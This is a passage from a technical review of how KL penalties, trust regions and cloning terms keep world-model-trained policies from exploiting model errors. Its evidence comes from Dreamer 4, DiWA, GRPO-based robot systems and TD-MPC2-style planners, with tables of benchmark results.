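The loss ignores the size of the advantage, which limits the effect of large model errors. If half the advantages in a batch are positive and half are negative, the loss acts like an ordinary KL-penalised objective in which every good action earns +1 and every bad action earns −1. If those signs stay fixed, the closed-form solution from the previous section multiplies the odds of a good action against a bad one by exp(2/0.3), or about 790. An action that the reference chooses once in 1,000 times, and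 that the model wrongly rates far above the alternatives, would then rise to a probability of 44%, whether the model overrates it by 1 or by 99. With the full predicted value in the objective, keeping the same action's probability below 50% despite an error of 99 required a β of about 14.

This protection has two weaknesses. An action wrongly given a positive advantage would rise from a 1% probability under the reference to 89%, and an error barely large enough to make the advantage positive would have the same effect as a huge one. If only one advantage in ten in the batch is positive, each positive one counts for more, and the difference between good and bad actions grows from 2 to 5.6. An action with a reference probability of one in 100 million could then become the most likely choice. These figures are for a single state where the signs of the advantages stay fixed. In training, the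 critic's value estimate gradually rises towards the inflated return, so the advantage shrinks and its sign becomes less reliable.

Hafner and colleagues ran 1,000 test episodes of 60 minutes each in the real game. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent obtained each item. The first agent is a behaviour-cloned policy built on Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google.

| Item | Gemma 3 agent | Dreamer 4's cloned policy | Full Dreamer 4 |
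|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 46.3% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron ingot | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to find diamonds in Minecraft from offline data alone, though it succeeded in only seven episodes. Its success rate exceeded 90% for every item up to the stone pickaxe. The middle column shows the same agent before imagined training, which makes it the most useful comparison here. Imagined training raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe by 12 percentage points and cut the average time to make one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. It made almost no difference on the earliest items, where the cloned policy already succeeded in nearly every episode.

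These gains were measured in the real game, so exploitation did not cancel the benefit of training in the model. Human players completed 14 of the 16 tasks they tried inside the model, but items in the inventory sometimes became unclear or changed over time, and a policy might learn to exploit these errors. It is unknown whether the KL term prevented this, because no run in the paper or its appendices changes β or removes the term. Hafner and colleagues say only that the balance between the three terms is "highly robust in practice".

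Other features of the design may have helped. For example, the world model learned its predictions only from an unfiltered sample of play, because training on successful sequences would have made it too optimistic. Even a run with β = 0 would be hard to interpret, since a collapse could come from PMPO's instability or from model exploitation.

### Removing the anchor in locomotion tasks

*Behavioral Priors and Dynamics Models* (2021) ran a test of this kind on an earlier offline agent, MABE, training it on three simulated walking and running robots with three sets of recordings for each. One set came from a half-trained policy, one from a policy's whole training history, and one from a mixture of half-trained and expert behaviour.

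MABE improves the reference policy before using it. It weights each recorded action by exp(ω/η), where ω is the action's estimated value, scaled to a maximum of 1, and η sets how strongly value affects the weight. It then clones the weighted data, so the reference favours actions with higher estimated value but cannot move arbitrarily far from the data. If ω lies between 0 and 1, the weighting multiplies no action's probability by more than exp(1/η), so it adds at most 1/η nats to the new policy's reverse KL from the data policy.

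The agent then trains on imagined rollouts with a reverse KL penalty. The designer chooses a target divergence, and training adjusts β to keep the policy's divergence near that target. The value estimates include the penalty, so any later departures from recorded behaviour that an action leads to also lower its estimated value. Dreamer 4 leaves the KL out of its value estimates, and its loss penalises only the departure in each state.

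MABE averaged 77.5 over the nine datasets, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert. Behaviour cloning alone averaged 31.7. MOPO, which trains in a similar world model but penalises uncertain predictions instead of departures from the data, averaged 42.1. The difference between MABE and MOPO is clearest for the one-legged Hopper robot with the partly expert data. MABE scored 110.5 and plain cloning 111.9, but MOPO scored only 23.7, even though the data contained everything it needed to act like an expert.

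MABE also included MOPO's uncertainty penalty, which made it possible to remove the components one at a time:

| Component removed | Change in average score | Datasets with a drop |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty towards the reference | −41% | 8 of 9 |
| Reinforcement learning in the model | −48% | 7 of 9 |
| Uncertainty penalty | −9% | 2 of 9 |

The first row is direct evidence that the KL term helps, even for an agent already protected by the uncertainty penalty. The second row shows that the anchored policy did much more than copy its reference. But the experiment measured only real scores, without comparing them with predicted scores, so we cannot tell reduced exploitation apart from the other benefits of staying near good behaviour.

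A further experiment shows that those other benefits can be large. The task was to run backwards on normal ground. The world model learned from recordings of forward walking on normal ground, and the reference came from an expert that walked backwards on a slippery surface. Staying close to this reference would take the policy away from the model's data, yet MABE was the only method tested that solved the task. A variant that started from the same reference but had no KL penalty afterwards failed, so the continuing penalty mattered, but here it worked by preserving a useful skill. This may also explain some of the 41% in the main experiment.

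The target divergence also needed a lot of tuning. *Behavioral Priors and Dynamics Models* used 0.1 nats for the partly expert datasets and searched over a grid of values for the others, choosing targets as high as 100. HalfCheetah is a running robot with six controls. If its policy and reference are normal distributions with the same spread, a target of 0.1 nats lets the policy shift all six controls at once by about 0.2 standard deviations each, while 100 nats allows shifts of 5.8 standard deviations, which hardly anchors the policy. The best results on that robot's half-trained data therefore came from a policy with almost no constraint from the reference, and the uncertainty penalty may have done more to prevent model exploitation there.

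### Removing the anchor in robot manipulation

The clearest evidence that a cloning term prevents exploitation comes from *DiWA* (Chandra, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2025), which measured success both inside and outside the world model. It fine-tuned *diffusion policies*, which turn random noise into an action over a series of small denoising steps, and used CALVIN, a simulated table-top with a robot arm, in place of the real world. The world model learned from six hours of undirected play, about 500,000 transitions, and then stayed fixed. For each of eight skills, a policy first learned by cloning 50 demonstrations, and a classifier trained on the same demonstrations provided the reward for fine-tuning inside the world model.

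Fine-tuning adds a cloning term, weighted by α, that keeps the policy's denoising steps close to those of the frozen original. This term is closely related to a KL penalty. An ordinary cloning loss, which trains the new policy to make the reference's actions as likely as possible, differs from the forward KL only by a constant.

With the term in place, the average success rate over the eight skills rose from 55% to 84% without further practice in CALVIN. Opening a drawer improved least, from 58% to 74%, and turning off a light bulb improved most, from 36% to 77%. An agent that practised in CALVIN needed about 2.5 million steps to match these results across all eight skills. Chandra and colleagues also fine-tuned three skills for a physical arm in a model trained on real recordings, and success on the arm improved substantially.

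A further set of runs differed only in α, the weight of the regularisation term. At zero, the policy achieved high success rates in the world model, but its success in CALVIN dropped considerably. At 0.5, it barely improved on the cloned policy. Moderate values gave good results in CALVIN, and the default was 0.05. This is the pattern that model exploitation should produce.

With zero weight on the fixed anchor, the policy exploited the world model despite other restraints. Training started from the cloned policy, the algorithm limited the size of each update, and fine-tuning changed only the last 10 of the 20 denoising steps.

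The anchor also did not make it safe to train indefinitely. On LIBERO-90, a second benchmark with much less data per scene, Chandra and colleagues had to set the amount of training separately for each skill to avoid exploitation. They trained two of the four skills for 3 million imagined steps, but one for only 1 million. They also advise testing intermediate versions of the policy on the physical robot.

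More recent robot work uses the same approach. *Dream to Remember* (2026), which trains a small module to steer a general-purpose robot policy, also uses a cloning weight of 0.05. It reports that a small weight can lead to exploitation and poor real-world performance, and that a larger one could confine the robot to its original behaviour. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) describes a plan to refine a pretrained robot policy in a world model while keeping it near its original behaviour and limiting the length of imagined rollouts.

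### When the reward is the model's error

*PROWL* (2026) offers an unusually severe test because it rewards an adversarial policy for the world model's prediction error. The errors that the policy finds are then used to train the model. The reference policy is VPT, which OpenAI cloned from video of people playing Minecraft.

With a weak KL penalty, the adversary learned to spin the camera. Rapid spinning earns a high reward because it makes every frame hard to predict, but the model learns little about the game from it. Stronger penalties suppressed the spinning, though a weight of 0.5 was still too weak in at least one run. Dreamer 4 uses 0.3 with a similar reference policy, but weights from different agents are not comparable because their rewards are on different scales.

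The anchored adversary still found errors that were useful for training the world model. This means that a policy can stay fairly close to human behaviour and still reach states that the model predicts badly. Anchoring excludes the strangest exploits first and leaves the errors that lie near ordinary play.

### How much improvement an anchor allows

A strong anchor also limits improvement, but the limit is less strict than it may seem. Suppose the reference succeeds in a fraction p of episodes and the new policy in a fraction q. The reverse KL between their whole trajectories must then be at least

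q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

Dreamer 4's improvement on the iron pickaxe, from 16.9% to 29.0%, requires a KL divergence from the reference policy of at least 0.045 nats over a whole episode. DiWA's improvement on the light bulb requires at least 0.36 nats. The true divergences are probably much larger, because some departures from the reference don't improve success and luck also affects the outcome. Still, the calculation shows that an anchored policy can do far better than its reference if the reference sometimes succeeds. It can choose the better of the familiar actions at each step, and these small improvements add up over a long task.

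An anchor is much more restrictive when the reference hardly ever succeeds. Going from one success in a million episodes to 90% takes at least 12 nats of reverse KL, and if the reference never succeeds, no finite amount is enough. The results in Minecraft are consistent with this. Imagined training helped most on items the cloned policy sometimes obtained. Diamonds, which the cloned policy never found in 1,000 episodes, remained very rare.

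The quality of the reference therefore matters as much as the weight on the KL penalty. MABE trained more stably and reached better final scores with its weighted reference than with a plain clone of all the data. Dreamer 4 similarly cloned only sequences in which players accomplished a task. *Behavioral Priors and Dynamics Models* left out the benchmark's recordings of random actions because a reference cloned from random behaviour would not be expected to help. A designer with poor data can weaken the penalty or let the reference change along with the policy, but either choice lets the policy move further from the states in the model's training data.

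A better reference policy does not correct a world model's errors about the task. In *Dream to Remember*, the world model reproduced the dynamics in its training data but not those of the LIBERO benchmark tasks. The researchers expected a policy trained inside the model to exploit these errors, so they trained on those tasks in the environment itself rather than relying on the cloning term to prevent exploitation. They used the world model only to rehearse earlier skills.

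## Does limiting each policy update work?

The penalties in the previous section compare every new policy with one frozen reference. A trust region uses a reference that moves. Each update must satisfy

KL(new policy ‖ previous policy) ≤ δ,

and the new policy then becomes the reference for the next update. This slows the policy's drift but sets no limit on the total.

If a robot has one control and its policy draws commands from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ, moving the mean by m gives a KL divergence of m²/(2σ²) nats between the old and new policies. A limit of δ = 0.01 nats per update therefore lets the mean move by up to 0.14σ each time. After 100 updates of that size in the same direction, the mean has moved by 14.1σ and the policy is 100 nats from where it started, although every update stayed within the limit. In general, T updates in the same direction can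 reach T²δ nats. If the directions were random, the average would be only Tδ, or 1 nat here. A persistent error in the world model makes the larger figure more likely, because it pushes every update the same way.

A penalty with a moving reference has the same weakness. In the earlier example with three actions, a weight of β = 3 kept the overrated action's probability at 2% while the reference stayed fixed. If the latest policy becomes the reference after each update, that probability is 2% after the first update, 30% after the second and 90% after the third. Each update multiplies the action probabilities by exp(Q/β), so n updates have the same effect as a single update with weight β/n.

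### Guided policy search

A moving reference makes good sense when the data move with it. Guided policy search, a family of robot-learning methods from the mid-2010s, worked this way. In the version that *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) describes, the robot first runs its current controller several times. Linear regression on those runs gives a simple world model for each time step, in which the next state is a linear function of the state and action plus normal noise. A planning method for linear systems then improves the controller, subject to

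KL(new trajectories ‖ previous trajectories) ≤ ε.

The robot runs the improved controller, and the loop repeats with fresh data.

A linear model of a robot arm is accurate only near the movements that produced its data. Without a limit on each update, the planner can change the controller drastically in one step and send the robot to states where the fitted dynamics are "arbitrarily incorrect", as *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Policies from Experience and Imitation* (2016) puts it. Applying the limit also takes little computation. According to *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search* (2015), the planner can find the right penalty weight by solving the problem three to five times. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015) traces this kind of update to several earlier papers, including one by Levine and Abbeel (2014).

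In this loop, the previous controller is also the policy that collected the latest data, so limiting each update limits the divergence that matters in the theory. The model is refitted to new data after every update, and the controller can change a lot over 100 updates without ever being far from its latest data. Agents with neural-network world models usually make many updates on each batch of real data. After the first one, the previous policy has already been trained inside the model since the data was collected, and staying close to it offers much less protection.

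### Many updates on one batch of data

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, started from a basic agent with one neural-network model. It trained its policy by calculating gradients back through whole imagined rollouts. On harder simulated robots, the policy exploited regions with little data, and performance was very unstable. Their own agent, ME-TRPO, makes three changes:

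- It trains several models on the same data, with different starting weights and a different order of examples. Each step of an imagined rollout uses one of them at random.
- It updates the policy with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which estimates the gradient from sampled rollouts and limits the KL divergence of each update.
- After every five updates, it compares the new policy with the old one in each model. Training on the current batch continues while more than 70% of the models predict an improvement, with a few extra updates allowed in case performance recovers.

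Kurutach and colleagues credit the ensemble with overcoming the errors of any single model, and TRPO with more stable learning and better final performance. Switching to TRPO added the KL limit but also changed how the agent estimates gradients, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the limit. TRPO also gave better results than a plain policy gradient, which has no such limit, and than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which restrains updates by the clipping described below. These results support using the KL limit to optimise a policy, but they don't show that it reduces exploitation.

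The ensemble determines when to stop, so it affects how far the policy drifts between batches more than the trust region does. In the one-control example, five updates of 0.01 nats in the same direction would put the policy 0.25 nats from the one that collected the data. Kurutach and colleagues found that stopping early based on a single model was not enough, because the model tends to repeat its own mistakes.

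*Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) kept the ensemble and the trust region but changed the policy's starting point. After each batch of real data, its agent, BREMEN, clones the behaviour in that batch. The new policy starts with the clone's average action and a standard deviation of 1. It then goes through a fixed number of trust-region updates inside the models, with no term pulling it back towards the clone.

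For an idealised version of BREMEN, they prove a bound on the total variation distance between the final policy and the data policy. If K is the KL divergence of the data policy from the clone, the distance after T updates is at most

√(K/2) + T √(δ/2).

The first term measures imperfect cloning, and the second grows with every update. With δ = 0.01, the second term passes 1 at the fifteenth update, and from then on the bound is uninformative. Even one update adds 0.07, which is 28 times the distance at which the return-gap bound gave a useful guarantee in the earlier example. In theory, therefore, BREMEN's protection comes from making few updates before restarting from a clone.

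Comparing BREMEN with ME-TRPO helps to separate these ingredients. Matsushima and colleagues tested both agents on four simulated robots, allowing each agent only 5 to 10 batches of real data, with 100,000 or 200,000 steps per batch. BREMEN learned successful policies from scratch. ME-TRPO often made little progress, even after an extensive search over settings, including the number of updates per batch. Both agents had an ensemble and a trust region, so these were not enough when new data came so rarely.

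Starting from a cloned policy seems to explain most of the difference, but not necessarily because it keeps the policy near its data. In this experiment, the clone imitates a batch collected by BREMEN's latest policy, so its average action should be close to that policy's. ME-TRPO also continues from its latest policy. The more obvious change is that BREMEN restores the noise in its actions to a standard deviation of 1, which may help it explore.

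Exploration cannot explain success in the offline setting, where the agent collects no data. BREMEN matched leading methods there on a million recorded transitions and could learn from 10 to 20 times fewer. Matsushima and colleagues also found that starting from a cloned policy and using trust-region updates outperformed an explicit KL penalty. By contrast, in the backwards-running test from the previous section, MABE failed when it started from its reference and had no penalty afterwards. A good starting point can be enough if training is short, but its influence fades with more updates.

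### Clipped updates in video world models

Since 2025, many researchers have used world models to improve *vision-language-action* (VLA) policies, which are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. These policies usually learn by imitating demonstrations, and often fail in situations the demonstrations don't cover. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes how video world models developed from tools for comparing candidate actions into simulators for reinforcement learning.

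Most of the systems below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. GRPO starts a group of imagined rollouts from the same recorded frames, and a learned classifier marks each one as a success (R = 1) or a failure (R = 0). Every action in rollout i then has the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Let r be an action's probability under the policy in training, divided by its probability under the old policy that generated the rollouts. GRPO maximises the average of

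min[ r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ],

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Once a good action's ratio reaches 1 + ε, raising its probability further in that round brings no benefit. For a bad action, the same happens at 1 − ε. GRPO can also subtract a KL penalty towards a fixed reference, but many systems leave it out.

Clipping works like a loose trust region. With ε = 0.1, if no ratio exceeded 1.1, the reverse KL from the old policy could be at most ln 1.1, or 0.095 nats. A ratio can still overshoot, because clipping removes the incentive to go further but doesn't prevent it. The old policy is also updated after every round, so changes can accumulate. An action whose probability rises by 10% each round would go from 1% to more than 50% in 42 rounds.

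GRPO can also magnify rare errors in the model. If one rollout in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is √7, or about 2.6, compared with 1 if half the group succeeds. A false success therefore gets more weight in the policy update when it is rarer in its group. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) discards any group whose rollouts all succeed or all fail, because it provides no gradient. If the policy would always fail in reality from some starting position, the only groups left from that position are those with a false success.

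Zhu and colleagues removed GRPO's KL penalty to save the memory a reference policy would use and to encourage new behaviour. New behaviour is useful for a robot trained only on demonstrations, but the world model is least likely to have good data on it. To reduce this risk, they first fine-tuned their world model on the policy's own rollouts, including failures. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also uses clipped GRPO without a KL penalty.

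Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *World-Env*, used the same clipping with ε = 0.1, again without a KL penalty. They calculated each rollout's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the other seven. The world model stayed fixed while the policy trained, but its data included attempts by the policy as well as human demonstrations. The final policy's average success on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated table-top tasks, was 79.6%, compared with 65.9% when the world model learned only from successful demonstrations.

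*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines clipped GRPO with a reverse KL penalty towards a reference policy, and also reduces the reward for imagined clips that a separate network scores as unreliable. The paper gives no value for the penalty's weight β and reports no run that removes only the penalty. HaWMPO's success rate averaged 63.7% on three groups of LIBERO tasks, against 60.9% for the paper's own version of WoVR. The run without the reliability score has exactly the same success rates as that version of WoVR, so the two are probably the same run. If that run had no KL penalty, as in the original WoVR, the gain of 2.8 percentage points combines the effects of the penalty and the score. If it had one, the gain doesn't measure the penalty's effect.

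The gain is also small compared with the difference in results between laboratories. Chen and colleagues' version of WoVR reached 49.6% success on the object-handling tasks with a world model that stayed fixed after its initial training. Jiang and colleagues reached 76.2% with a fixed model and nearly the same starting success rate.

*WISE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss that ties the policy to a reference, but doesn't define the loss, give its weight or report a run without it. The policy update raises the prediction error on actions with negative advantages, so the reference loss may be meant to keep training stable as much as to prevent exploitation, as with Dreamer 4's PMPO.

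In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) generated 500 imagined rollouts per task and used a vision-language model to pick out the successes. They then trained the policy to imitate these along with real successes, without clipping or an explicit KL penalty. They interpret this as an approximation to KL-regularised reinforcement learning. The exact solution would weight each action by exp(A/β), whereas VLAW gives successful rollouts a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0.

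VLAW has no β to set how close the policy stays, but its filter also limits each update. If a fraction p of the imagined rollouts pass, the KL divergence of the selected rollouts from the full set is ln(1/p). Over a whole episode, this is 0.69 nats when half pass and 4.6 nats when one in 100 passes. Like a trust region, the limit applies to one round at a time, because the improved policy generates the next set of rollouts.

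The table gives average success rates before and after training in the world model. The figures for WMPO come from tests by Jiang and colleagues, and those for WISE use the first of its two starting policies.

| System | Clipped ratio | Penalty towards a reference | Simulated tasks | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-Env | Yes, ε = 0.1 | None | 74.9% → 79.6% | 25.0% → 42.5% |
| WMPO | Yes | None | 40.5% → 50.9% | 51.1% → 64.5% |
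| WoVR | Yes | None | 40.5% → 69.5% | 51.1% → 80.0% |
| HaWMPO | Yes | KL, weight not given | 48.7% → 63.7% | 67.5% → 80.0% |
| WISE | No | Undefined loss, weight not given | 49.7% → 59.5% | 60.0% → 77.5% |
| VLAW | No | None | Not applicable | Up 39.2 points |

All six systems improved outside the world model, four of them without a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, so that penalty is not always necessary. The table cannot show whether it would have helped those four, because the systems differ in their tasks, starting policies and world models. Some of the physical tests were also small. HaWMPO's robot succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts before training and 32 of 40 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

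In DiWA, limiting each update without the cloning term did not prevent exploitation. The newer systems may have avoided exploitation partly because they trained only briefly; Chen and colleagues, for example, stopped after 200 steps. Several of the newer world models had also learned from the policy's own failures, which should leave fewer false successes for the policy to exploit.

### Moving the model instead of the policy

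WoVR deals with drift by updating the world model to match the changed policy. Jiang and colleagues first train the model on 1,500 rollouts from the starting policy and improve the policy inside it. They then collect 1,000 rollouts from the improved policy, retrain the model on them and continue improving the policy. They call this policy-aligned co-evolution, or PACE. It follows the same principle as guided policy search, but refreshes the model once instead of after every policy update.

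The training curves show why a refresh is useful. Before the refresh, success in the world model could keep rising while success in the LIBERO simulator, which stood in for reality, lagged behind. Clipping each policy update did not prevent this gap. After the refresh, the two curves followed each other more closely.

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether more data alone explained the benefit. The table shows average success rates on two groups of LIBERO tasks, where the starting policy scored 50.0%.

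| Data for the world model | Success |
|---|---|
| 1,500 rollouts from the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 rollouts from the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the starting policy and 1,000 from the improved policy | 82.5% |

Another 1,000 rollouts from the old policy added 1.7 points, while the same number from the improved policy added 6.7. This is good evidence that drift away from the model's data was holding the policy back. A KL penalty addresses the same drift without new rollouts, but it does so by restricting how much the policy can change. Jiang and colleagues did not compare the penalty with collecting new rollouts.

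VLAW updates its world model in a similar way. In each of two rounds, Guo and colleagues collected 50 real rollouts per type of task and retrained the world model on them before generating imagined ones. They tested the model by replaying recorded actions from 50 short clips of the robot handling objects. A model trained only on expert demonstrations predicted 39 successes, of which 11 were really failures. After training on the policy's own rollouts as well, it predicted 27 successes, of which only one was really a failure. False successes matter particularly in VLAW because the policy imitates every imagined success that passes the filter. On the physical robot, adding the imagined successes to the training data raised the success rate by 11.6 percentage points.

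## Does tying the policy to the planner help?

In some world-model agents, a planner chooses the action at every step. The learned policy supplies candidate actions and helps train the value function that the planner uses. A KL term can keep this policy close to the planner, in which case the reference for the KL term is the output of a search inside the world model.

### Planning with a learned value

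The best-known agent of this kind is TD-MPC2, from 2023. Its planner uses *model predictive path integral* control (MPPI). Like the related cross-entropy method, MPPI repeatedly refits a normal distribution to the best action sequences, but unlike it, MPPI weights each of them by exp(predicted return/τ), where τ is a temperature. TD-MPC2 also adds some sequences that the policy proposes. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists settings for this planner in which each of six rounds scores 512 sequences, including 24 from the policy, and keeps the best 64.

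Each sequence is only three actions long, so the planner adds a learned value V for everything that comes later:

predicted return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V(z₃).

Here z₃ is the model's compressed description of the state after three steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a steady reward of 1 per step, the full return is 100. The three predicted rewards contribute 2.97 and the learned value contributes 97.03. The planner searches for actions that maximise the sum of the predicted rewards and the learned value, so it can exploit an error in either, even though the value function is not strictly part of the world model.

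### Why the value function goes wrong

TD-MPC2 trains the value of a recorded action towards

r + γQ(z′, a′),

where r and z′ are the reward and state that followed, and a′ is the action the policy would take next. The planner chose almost all the recorded actions, but the policy chooses a′. If the two disagree, the target depends on the value of an action that the agent has rarely or never tried. The policy also trains to maximise Q, so it tends to pick actions that Q overrates. The inflated estimate then spreads to earlier states. This is the *policy–planner mismatch*.

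An agent that acted on its policy would soon try the overrated action, receive less reward than predicted and correct the estimate. Planning can delay this correction. Lin and colleagues give an example with six states, two of which end the episode. When episodes start on the left, a planner that looks one step ahead always reaches the better ending, worth 10, so it never visits the overrated one and never corrects the error. When a later episode starts on the right, the same error leads the planner to the worse ending.

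Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns its policy earned over 100 episodes. The error was 15% for a hopping robot with four controls and 231% for a trotting dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61 controls, it was 746% on a sliding task and 2,159% on a running task.

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. When an MPPI planner chose the actions for MR.Q, an agent that normally acts on its policy, overestimation appeared in nearly every environment and performance fell on 16 of 17 tasks. Model error does not explain the fall, since MR.Q's model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's, and TD-MPC2 gained from the same planner on 12 of the 17 tasks.

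The mismatch does not always make estimates too high. *Dream-MPC* found that TD-MPC2 underestimated returns on Dog Run, and more severely when it trained without the planner.

### Constraining the policy or cloning the planner

Lin and colleagues' agent, TD-M(PC)², stores the planner's action distribution with every recorded step and adds a term that keeps the policy close to it. The planner stays unconstrained so that it can still explore. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. It reduced overestimation on all four tasks above and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. On the DeepMind Control Suite, whose robots have fewer controls, the average gain was small.

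In tests on two tasks, Dog Trot and humanoid running, scores were similar with a constraint weight of 0.05, the normal weight of 1 and pure cloning of the planner.

*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents BMPC, an agent whose policy learns only by imitating the planner's action distributions. Old plans come from weaker networks, so BMPC refreshes some of them by planning again for 20 stored samples at every tenth update. This takes about 1% as much planning as earlier methods that refreshed nearly every sample before using it. On DeepMind Control tasks, BMPC's policy performed almost as well alone as with the planner, whereas TD-MPC2's policy did much worse without the planner on the harder tasks.

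Wang and colleagues then used Dog Run and Humanoid Run to test how the cloned policy helps. Adding it to TD-MPC2 only as a source of proposals for the planner did not improve performance. Performance improved when the cloned policy also supplied the action a′ for training the value function, so the benefit came through the value function. Part of that benefit may be unrelated to overestimation, because cloning also makes the value function describe a stronger policy, whose future returns are closer to what the planner will achieve.

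### PO-MPC and its sweep of the KL weight

Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, treat TD-MPC2 and BMPC as two ends of one scale. Their framework, PO-MPC, trains the policy to maximise

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ − β KL(π(·|zₜ) ‖ π_plan(·|zₜ)) ) ],

where π_plan represents the planner's choices. Setting β to zero gives TD-MPC2's objective, and a very large β gives pure cloning. At each state, the policy maximises

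E[Q_β(z, a)] − β KL(π(·|z) ‖ π_plan(·|z)),

with a value function that also counts later penalties:

Q_β(z, a) = E[ r + γ( Q_β(z′, a′) − β log [π(a′|z′)/π_plan(a′|z′)] ) ].

PO-MPC uses Q_β only to train the policy. A second, ordinary value function scores the planner's candidates, so the KL penalty does not distort the plans directly.

TD-M(PC)² is a rougher version of the same idea. It uses the ordinary value function and rewards the policy for actions that are likely under the planner, but it leaves out most of the entropy term, which would keep the policy random. With its published weights, and ignoring the value term, the best Gaussian policy would have one-hundredth of the planner's standard deviation, whereas with a true reverse KL it would match the planner's.

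PO-MPC's main version trains another network, the *learned prior*, to summarise the stored plans, which come from many stages of training and are inconsistent with one another. It uses this network as π_plan and measures the policy's KL divergence from it. On HumanoidBench, using the learned prior worked as well on average as using the stored plans directly, and better on some tasks. It also made the KL term smaller and less variable.

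Serra-Gomez and colleagues tested weights of 0.1, 1 and 9 on seven DeepMind Control tasks and 14 HumanoidBench tasks. PO-MPC rescales the value and KL terms by their recent spread, so these weights give the KL term roughly 10%, 50% and 90% of the influence. The table gives the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) over five runs per task, with 95% confidence intervals. The second column leaves out the reaching task because its scores are on a different scale.

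| KL weight | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (TD-MPC2) | 886 [639, 953] | 255 [103, 598] |
| 0.1 | 940 [725, 974] | 532 [210, 829] |
| 1 | 939 [730, 971] | 723 [417, 917] |
| 9 | 938 [728, 972] | 744 [438, 912] |
| Cloning only (BMPC) | 936 [732, 968] | 590 [261, 868] |

Once there was a KL term, its weight made almost no difference on DeepMind Control. On HumanoidBench, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 added 191 points, and raising it to 9 added only 21 more. These three rows are the cleanest comparison because only the weight changes. TD-MPC2 and BMPC ran on separate code, and BMPC also learns its value function differently, so pure cloning may not account for all of the drop from 744 to 590.

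The confidence intervals are so wide that even those for no KL term and for a KL weight of 9 overlap on HumanoidBench. Most of the width probably comes from differences between tasks, because the intervals for single tasks are often much narrower. On the pole task, for example, TD-MPC2 scored 142 [48, 244] and PO-MPC with a weight of 1 scored 960 [880, 963].

The next table shows eight of the HumanoidBench tasks. The target scores come from the benchmark, as listed in *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026).

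| Task | Target | No KL | 0.1 | 1 | 9 | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 700 | 149 | 899 | 907 | 884 | 828 |
| Pole | 700 | 142 | 338 | 960 | 908 | 775 |
| Slide | 700 | 174 | 451 | 733 | 620 | 314 |
| Balance (simple) | 800 | 66 | 69 | 363 | 690 | 87 |
| Stair | 700 | 58 | 108 | 326 | 339 | 81 |
| Hurdle | 700 | 97 | 221 | 218 | 203 | 196 |
| Maze | 1200 | 275 | 234 | 347 | 354 | 350 |
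| Balance (hard) | 800 | 66 | 62 | 68 | 69 | 58 |

Some KL term is necessary on the running task, but its strength hardly matters, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' result on the same task. Their finding does not hold on the pole and simple balancing tasks, where a weight of 0.1 was far too weak.

No setting reached the target on the last five tasks. Serra-Gomez and colleagues suggest that the maze and hard balancing tasks need more exploration than any of these agents do. Scores below the target can also be misleading, because HumanoidBench rewards the robot at every step for staying upright. Boyalakuntla and colleagues' agents had a success rate of 0% on the maze but still scored about 350, the same as PO-MPC's best result.

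The sweep is good evidence that the KL term can improve real return. Together with Lin and colleagues' measurements, it suggests the term corrects value estimates for actions the planner rarely tries. But Serra-Gomez and colleagues did not report value errors or compare predicted with real return, so the sweep does not measure how much exploitation the term prevented.

### A less favourable comparison

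Chang and colleagues independently tested several of these agents, but not PO-MPC, with ten runs per task. They ran HumanoidBench with and without the robot's hands, which add many controls. Scores are final returns divided by 1,000.

| Agent | Humanoid with hands | Humanoid without hands | DeepMind Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| TD-M(PC)² | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| BMPC | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
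| BOOM | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| MRS.Q | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

BOOM is another agent that ties its policy to the planner. TD-M(PC)² doubled TD-MPC2's score on the version of HumanoidBench with hands, but all three constrained agents did worse than TD-MPC2 on the version without hands. PO-MPC's HumanoidBench results all come from the version with hands, where such a constraint can help most.

Chang and colleagues suggest that the constraint can hurt because the planner is an unstable reference. Its choices changed more during training than the policy's did. A learned prior might reduce this problem, but they did not test one.

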